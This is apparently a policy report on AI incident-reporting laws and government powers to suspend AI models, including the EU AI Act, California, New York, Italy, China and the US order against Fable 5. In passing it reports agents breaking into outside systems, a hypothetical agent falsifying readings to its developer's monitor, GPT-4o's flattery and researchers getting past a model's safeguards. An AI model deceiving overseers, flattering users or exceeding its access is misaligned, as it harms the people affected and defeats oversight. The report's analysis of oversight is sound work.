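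OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days, while the Australian government waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare incident. The September incident led OpenAI to pause some of its most advanced training, which would have been hard to do unnoticed. A company also has less reason to delay reporting a problem that its own monitor caught, so OpenAI might not be as quick to disclose one that its monitor missed.

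## What developers must report to governments

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident. Laws in the EU, California and New York limit how long some developers can wait to report incidents, but the limits cover only grave incidents and some don't apply yet.

Governments get information about AI systems in four main ways. The law may require a company to keep monitoring its product and to hold records that officials can inspect. The company may also have to report when something goes wrong, though this depends on it noticing the problem. Officials can send the company questions if they know what to ask. Government testers can also examine the model themselves.

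### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, following a written plan kept with the technical documentation. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and border control, and safety components of products such as toys and lifts. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plans, but the EU dropped that idea in July 2026 through an amending law known as the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026). The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies can then fit the monitoring to their own products, but officials will find it harder to compare companies' plans.

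The provider also has to know whether the system in use is still the one that passed its assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it through overnight updates and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make changes outside the provider's oversight. The provider insists it is the same system, and its accuracy is stable, but many of the clinicians want a full reassessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", so someone has to decide whether any of the updates was substantial.

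Article 73 covers serious incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the Act's definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

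The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for an incident involving critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate, and the authorities have seven days to act on the report, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains.

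Most reports go to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. If one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such systems. The AI Office must promptly inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the incident happened.

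The duty to report under Article 73 probably begins on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk products. The article belongs to a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026, under the general rule in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended text. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules that classify them until the two later dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

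### The EU's duties for the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

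The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply, sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

Article 55 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI was slow to discover its role, which it learned of on 20 July and announced on 21 July. If the officials are right, it told the Commission within about a day of finding out.

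Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One gap is that the Act's definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm. If OpenAI had caught its agents on the open internet a day before they reached Hugging Face, it probably would have had no duty to tell anyone, even though the near miss would have been very informative.

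### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu and colleagues quote four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
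- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The last kind can be reportable before anyone is hurt, which makes California's definition broader than the EU's in this respect. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Otherwise the threshold for reporting is high. Nobody is known to have been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so the attack would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would be even harder to fit into the definition, because the model flattered its users and did not deceive its developer.

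New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. New York gives developers less time to report incidents than California does.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | When the clock starts | When the duty applies |
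|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident | In practice, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Under the Code, the developer learns that its model was involved | Since 2 August 2025 |
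| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | California's definition | 72 hours | The developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | From 1 January 2027 |

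### An incident that nobody notices for 60 days

Suppose a developer's agent controls the chemical dosing at a city's waterworks. On day 0 it starts adding too much of one chemical and sends false readings to the developer's monitor. People fall ill, one of them dies, and the damage to the plant is irreversible. The developer discovers this on day 60. Assume every law in the table is in force and the incident meets all their definitions.

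| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report | Share of the total that passed before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | Day 61 | 98% |
| EU, critical infrastructure | 2 days | Day 62 | 97% |
| New York | 72 hours | Day 63 | 95% |
| EU, death | 10 days | Day 70 | 86% |
| EU, other serious harm; California, ordinary limit | 15 days | Day 75 | 80% |

Even under the slowest rule, which gives developers 15 days to report, four-fifths of the delay comes before the developer finds the problem. If legislators cut that limit to one day, the government would hear 14 days sooner. If the developer found the problem in half the time, the government and the people drinking the water would hear 30 days sooner.

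A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner. It may even discourage them from looking, since a company that seldom looks for incidents will have few to report and will never miss a deadline. A monitoring duty like the one in Article 72 matters because it lets an authority fault a company for failing to look. Article 73 also helps a little where the deadline runs from when the deployer learns of the incident. If the waterworks noticed the problem on day 30, the 15-day limit could expire on day 45, more than two weeks before the developer knew anything. Developers therefore have a good reason to make sure their customers tell them about problems promptly.

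A report filed on day 61 comes too late to help the first people who fall ill. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. In this example, the report could protect other cities that use the same agent, if an official reads it promptly and knows which cities those are.

### Requests for information and government testing

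Officials can request information from developers before an incident occurs. In August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

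It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers falsely. It must answer if the AI Office makes the request by formal decision. However, these requests concerned models, for which the Commission has a separate power under Article 91, so the title does not establish whether they were binding. A developer would be unwise to ignore one in any case, because the AI Office can follow up by evaluating the model.

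A government can request information that no incident report would contain, such as what share of a model's traffic the developer monitors. But the answer is the developer's own account, and it may be out of date within weeks.

Government testers can look for faults that a developer has missed or not reported. As of May 2026, five developers had voluntary agreements with the US federal government that cover testing both before and after a model's release. Because the agreements are voluntary, officials may be unable to test a model if its developer doesn't want them to. Testers also learn little from the model itself about how millions of people are using it.

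### What aviation and medicine do

Planes come close to crashing far more often than they crash, and aviation investigators learn from both. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system is run by NASA rather than by the regulator that can suspend a pilot's licence, and NASA's staff remove names from the reports. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty as well, though these protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

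Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. One might have been useful in 2026, when models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all broke into outside systems during tests between April and July. If the first company to have such an incident had noticed it in time, a confidential notice could have prompted the others to check whether their own tests were cut off from the internet.

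Near-miss reports would be harder to keep confidential in AI because there are so few leading developers. Even with the names removed, people in the industry could guess which company a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board came from. Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to hold a company to account, so a near-miss system could add to the duty to report serious incidents but should not replace it.

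Medicine relies more on databases of adverse events, which are harms that follow a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that VAERS analysts look for events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk appeared limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by age and sex from the start.

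Voluntary reporting systems miss many events because someone has to notice the harm, suspect the cause, find out where to report it and take the trouble to do so. Slow or mild harms are especially likely to go unreported. The share of harmed people who report can also change. If one in 20 harmed patients files a report this year and one in 10 does so next year, after a newspaper story, the number of reports will double even if the treatment is no more dangerous. An adverse-event database is therefore good at revealing possible problems but poor at measuring how common they are.

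Existing databases of AI incidents, which rely heavily on the press, are even less useful for measuring rates. The OECD's monitor collects news reports of actual harm, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses and submissions from the public. Dai and colleagues point out that most entries in such collections are news events, such as the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Researchers can count these events by type but can't learn from them how often a particular chatbot gives dangerous advice.

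### Reports from the people affected

People outside the developer sometimes know about a problem first, as the administrator of the German wiki did. Even in ordinary computing operations, automatic monitors miss many incidents. Yan and colleagues, whom Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people reported 38.3% of the incidents in a set of generative AI cloud services, and monitors reported the rest.

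The EU has opened three channels for reports from people other than the developer, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anyone can use the complaints tool to report a suspected violation by a provider or deployer that the AI Office supervises, but they must identify themselves and cannot use it for the duties that apply to general-purpose models. Engineers, contractors and others who work with a provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which has a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions. Companies that build on another developer's model can file a complaint about that developer.

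These channels are for suspected violations of the law. A user who has had a disturbing conversation may not know whether it was illegal or whether anyone else has had one like it. For such cases, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report their experiences with one system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. One person's bad experience may mean little, but 300 similar reports in a week after an update would be hard to dismiss. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

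Dai and colleagues treat the reaction to the GPT-4o update as an accidental version of it. Users posted and shared so many examples of the model's flattery that the problem was obviously general. But the flattery was funny and easy to show in a screenshot. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. National magazines covered those accounts, but they didn't lead to any comparable action by OpenAI. The problem was probably harder to fix, and Dai and colleagues suspect that individual stories were also less persuasive than a visible mass of complaints.

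Combining reports takes some care, because some people complain more readily than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply to a bank for loans and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. A charity receives 100 reports of unfair refusals, 30 from the minority and 70 from everyone else. The reporting rates are

30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% and 70 ÷ 9,000 = 0.78%,

so members of the minority reported about 3.9 times as often. If they are at most twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, unfair refusals must still be at least 1.9 times as common among them. If they could be four times as likely to report, the whole difference might come from their readiness to complain. The charity's conclusion depends on an assumption about behaviour, which it could check by investigating a random sample of refusals.

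The reporting scheme also needs someone to run it, such as the developer, an organization that uses the system, or a government or charity. A developer knows when it changed its system and can fix it, but it can also define the problem too narrowly or ignore the reports. A hospital that collects its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taker might find that the tool tends to make errors when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule. It can then warn its staff while it presses the supplier for changes. A government or charity has much less information and cannot change the product, but it can apply legal or public pressure.

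That pressure has sometimes worked. FairFare, a project that collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them to organise and influenced legislation. Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos and that non-English speakers were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

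### The burden on companies and agencies

Critics usually object that reporting requirements cost companies money and leave agencies with more bad data than they can use. EU legislators accepted part of this objection, acknowledging in the omnibus that late standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the high-risk rules partly for that reason. A small firm that sells one recruitment tool in several countries might have to learn each authority's procedures and then report the same event again under data protection law.

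Agencies also have reason to worry about the volume of complaints. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent in a complaint each week, an agency would receive 50,000. At ten minutes each, reading them would take more than 8,300 hours, a full week's work for about 208 people. An agency that handles complaints one at a time may also fail to act on patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the collected complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing them together.

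A legislature can exempt small companies by setting thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls imperfect but necessary. The report also suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that companies' reports uncover, so a state may not need a new agency for every kind of harm. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template, which would spare companies some duplicate work and make reports easier to compare. Agencies could also use software to group similar complaints, as Clio does with conversations, and have staff read a sample from each group.

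These remedies are more convincing for some kinds of reporting than for others. Reporting serious incidents places little burden on the largest developers, which have the staff to do it, or on an agency, which could easily read a separate report on every case disclosed in 2026. Public complaints are numerous, but an agency can group and sample them because it mainly needs to identify patterns.

Near misses are the most difficult events to write reporting rules for. OpenAI's monitor of its staff's coding agents raised about a thousand alerts, many of which staff had set off on purpose. If the law required a report on every alert like these, the few important ones would be easy to overlook. But if the company could choose which alerts to report, the government might never have heard about the one on 27 June, because the staff on call had decided that the test could continue.

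## When governments can restrict or stop a system

To stop a dangerous AI system, a government needs legal authority, enough knowledge to judge whether to intervene, and a practical way to make the system stop. In practice, that usually means getting the developer or the host to switch it off. Some governments have one of these without the others. In June 2026 the US government got two of Anthropic's models switched off within hours, on legal grounds that lawyers dispute. The European Commission has clearer legal authority but isn't known to have used it to stop any model.

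### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can take these steps through the AI Office.

1. It requests information, as it did in August.
2. It evaluates the model under Article 92, either to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.
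3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding.
4. Under Article 93 it requests that the developer meet a neglected duty, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses such a request.

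Article 93 sets a clear condition for requesting steps to reduce a risk, but a vague one for the more severe measure of withdrawal or recall. The European Commission's *Article 93*, a copy of the amended text, allows the Commission to request risk-reducing steps only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal or recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires such measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence, but a developer can't tell from the article how much is enough.

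The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with its request up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The Commission must let the developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. But procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, allow it to request measures before it opens a fining case, so a dangerous model could be taken off the market before the case ends.

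By early October 2026 the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93. The requests for information were the only known use of its new powers.

The EU AI Office may be limited more by its knowledge than by its authority. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also cannot switch off a model itself, so the developer has to carry out any withdrawal.

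Other bodies share responsibility for the systems built on these models, and the Commission sometimes uses other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The AI Act's own ban on systems that generate such images without consent does not take effect until 2 December 2026.

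### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

In 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation to stop a chatbot. The regulation lets the authority ban a company from processing people's personal data. A chatbot can't answer without processing what the user types, so banning a company from processing Italians' data in effect stops it from serving them.

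On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed the titles of some users' conversations and some payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It also objected to how the company had gathered training data and to the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age.

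These changes were modest but real, and the Garante got them quickly because OpenAI wanted to keep serving Italians. The Garante took much longer to decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, fining it €15 million in December 2024, nearly 21 months after the order. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek but achieved less. On 28 January 2025 it asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the company stored it. The next day, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

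The order did not remove the app from the phones of people who already had it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so Italians could run R1 on their own computers or use it through another company. The Garante had the same legal authority in both cases, but much less practical power over a company that denied operating in Italy.

### How the US government stopped Mythos 5 and Fable 5

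Mythos is an Anthropic model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release, and in April 2026 gave about 50 organisations access so they could test their own systems. The White House objected when Anthropic planned to add about 70 more, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that computing power was not a constraint.

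Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the White House. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump then told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to qualify, using classified tests. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

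A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

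The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software weaknesses. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the danger grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

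Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the suspension took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, but outsiders could check tests of this kind. The government's evidence is harder to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that.

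The department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to notify it quickly of serious ways to bypass their safeguards.

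### The legal basis of the order

The letter used an unusual power that lets the export control bureau privately tell a company it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but applying one to people who send questions to a chatbot was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several difficulties with this use.

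| What the order assumed | Why lawyers doubted it |
|---|---|
| The model itself is a controlled technology | An earlier rule on AI had covered model weights, not models, and the administration no longer enforced it |
| Using the model remotely counts as an export | In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law |
| The danger justified a rule for every foreign national | The regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia |

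One argument for treating remote access as an export is that it gives away part of the technology, because a foreign company can sometimes copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because existing rules do not treat merely potential access to a technology as its release. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework plausible on its face. He argued that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks.

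Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to cancel the order, but dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. No court ruled on the order, so the government can still claim the same power in future.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". It released the model widely on 9 July, after further government testing.

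Axios reported in *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that a source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release a model.

The denial is accurate about the executive order, but it doesn't fit well with how other officials described events. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's process. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best model three days after launch has a strong reason to ask the government before releasing its own. The critics are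 therefore probably right that this worked much like licensing, though only for a few companies and without published rules.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and does not plan to publish it, so the public doesn't know which models it covers or which partners get early access, Fortune (2026) reported. The framework gives the government more information about models. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already completed more than 40 model assessments by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, though Congress has never given the centre a permanent basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could miss dangers if its criteria are too narrow or its reviews too short.

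### China's rules on human-like AI

China instead wrote industry-wide rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a person and build an emotional relationship with the user, and announced them before they took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a staff member take over if a user spoke of suicide. Regulators could have suspended a service that refused to correct violations, and app stores would have shared responsibility for removing it.

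Some companies switched off features without being individually ordered to. In July, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents before the rules took effect. Companies that face possible suspension may prefer to withdraw a feature that might not comply, even if many people use it harmlessly.

The Chinese government has strong legal authority and practical means to restrict or stop a system, since the main services, their developers and the app stores are within its reach. It is harder to judge from outside how much the government knows. Emotional dependence develops over weeks of private conversation, so a regulator can detect it only by relying on the companies or reading the conversations itself. Reading them is especially worrying where courts are not independent.

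### What an order cannot reach

A government can order domestic companies, such as app stores and internet providers, to block a foreign service. This makes the service harder to use, but determined users can often get around the block, and the developer can keep serving users in other countries. In July, Moonshot AI of China released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. An American order that restricts only American models could therefore leave attackers with a good alternative. Sacks complained that the rest of the world would not follow US rules.

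Kimi K3 is also open-weight, so even the Chinese government could not withdraw every copy. Governments can still act against businesses that host it.

When the developer does host the model, officials depend on the developer to carry out the order, and the design of its service limits what it can do. The Commerce Department wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so Americans lost access too. Cloud companies also offered Fable 5, and other businesses had built it into their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some providers might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless their customers intervened. A government would need to know about all of these routes to check that an order has worked.

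Stopping a model can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Legion said that each day of the order disrupted its product, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. CEPA, a think tank, argued that the shutdown hurt people who use such models to defend computers against attack. Anthropic's other models remained available, which limited the damage. The harm could be much greater if a hospital depended on a model that no other could replace.

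A sudden order may also push customers towards systems that are harder to oversee. After the Fable episode, a Japanese AI lab advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and the US defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate, according to Lawfare. If many customers did so, the next emergency order would reach fewer users.

### Emergency powers and their safeguards

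Governments have good reason to want a power they can use within hours. If a new model lets ordinary criminals break into banks, a regulator that must first complete an evaluation and a dialogue will probably act too late. But officials who decide quickly will sometimes be wrong, and a government could also punish a company by switching off its main product.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence a suspension needs. It is worthwhile when

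chance that it prevents the attack × damage from the attack > daily cost to users × days suspended.

Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an attack would do $2 billion of damage and suspending the system costs users $20 million a day. A 5% chance of preventing the attack is worth $100 million, enough to justify a five-day suspension. An 18-day suspension would cost $360 million, so the chance would have to be at least 18%. If attackers can easily use another model, the chance might be only 0.5%, which is worth $10 million and justifies half a day. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension while testers find out how serious the danger is, but the government needs better evidence to extend it.

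A law could make an emergency order expire after, say, seven days unless the government gave a judge written reasons to extend it. Under that rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend the Fable order by 19 June or let it lapse. The time limit would do little harm in a real emergency, because the government should have evidence to show by then.

With a threshold, officials and developers would know what justifies an order. After the Fable episode, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. Companies shouldn't set the threshold for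 orders against themselves, but a government could use similar criteria with its own testers. It could publish the criteria and keep the test questions secret, so that developers know the rule without learning how to pass the test.

The threshold should also apply to every comparable model. At the time of the Fable order, Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that politics motivated the order, but favouritism would be harder to hide if the government had to either restrict those models too or explain why it treated them differently.

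An appeal has to be fast to be useful. Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later. Customers as well as developers should be able to appeal, because a developer may be reluctant to sue a government whose goodwill it needs. Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, both reasons to avoid open hostility.

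A second agency could also check the evidence. Kessler said the Fable letter went out without the kind of interagency process used for export licences, and that none was required. Requiring another agency's approval beforehand might delay an order by a day or two when hours matter. The second agency could instead review an urgent order within 48 hours after it takes effect, and suspend it if the evidence is too weak.

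## Whether oversight can keep up with the pace of machine learning

The US order against Fable 5 took effect within hours, but most public oversight takes months or years. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes gave an early version in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

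David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what effects it will have. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. GPT-4o followed this pattern on a small scale. When OpenAI released it in May 2024, withdrawing it would have upset few people, but nobody had seen how attached users would become. By the time families began suing in August 2025, too many users relied on it for OpenAI to remove it easily.

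A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, although the policy analyst Adam Thierer has called the dilemma a restatement of that problem. Even a legislature that could pass a law in a week would not have known in May 2024 what to forbid. Collingridge proposed changing technology in small steps, keeping designs flexible and limiting the harm from mistakes so that people could learn from them. A developer does something like this when it releases a model to a few users first and keeps the old version ready. Publishing a model's weights does the opposite, because nobody can recall them.

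### When an assessment takes longer than an update

Suppose an outside assessor needs 26 weeks to test a system that its developer updates every six weeks. By the time the assessor finishes, the developer has replaced four versions. The version the assessor tested was replaced in week 6, so it has been out of use for 20 weeks.

If an assessment takes *T* weeks and the developer updates the system every *U* weeks, the share of each version's life for which a current result exists is

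1 − *T* ÷ *U*, or zero if *T* is longer than *U*.

If an assessment starts when a version is released and takes 26 weeks, but each version is replaced after six weeks, the result arrives too late to apply to the version in use. Halving the assessment to 13 weeks would not fix this. A four-week assessment would provide a current result for the last two weeks of each version's use.

An assessment of one version of a system can still hold for later versions if they are much alike. Suppose each update has a probability *q* of changing whatever the assessor measured, independently of the others. After *n* updates, the chance that the old result still holds is (1 − *q*)^*n*.

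| Chance that an update changes the result | Chance that the result still holds after four updates |
|---|---|
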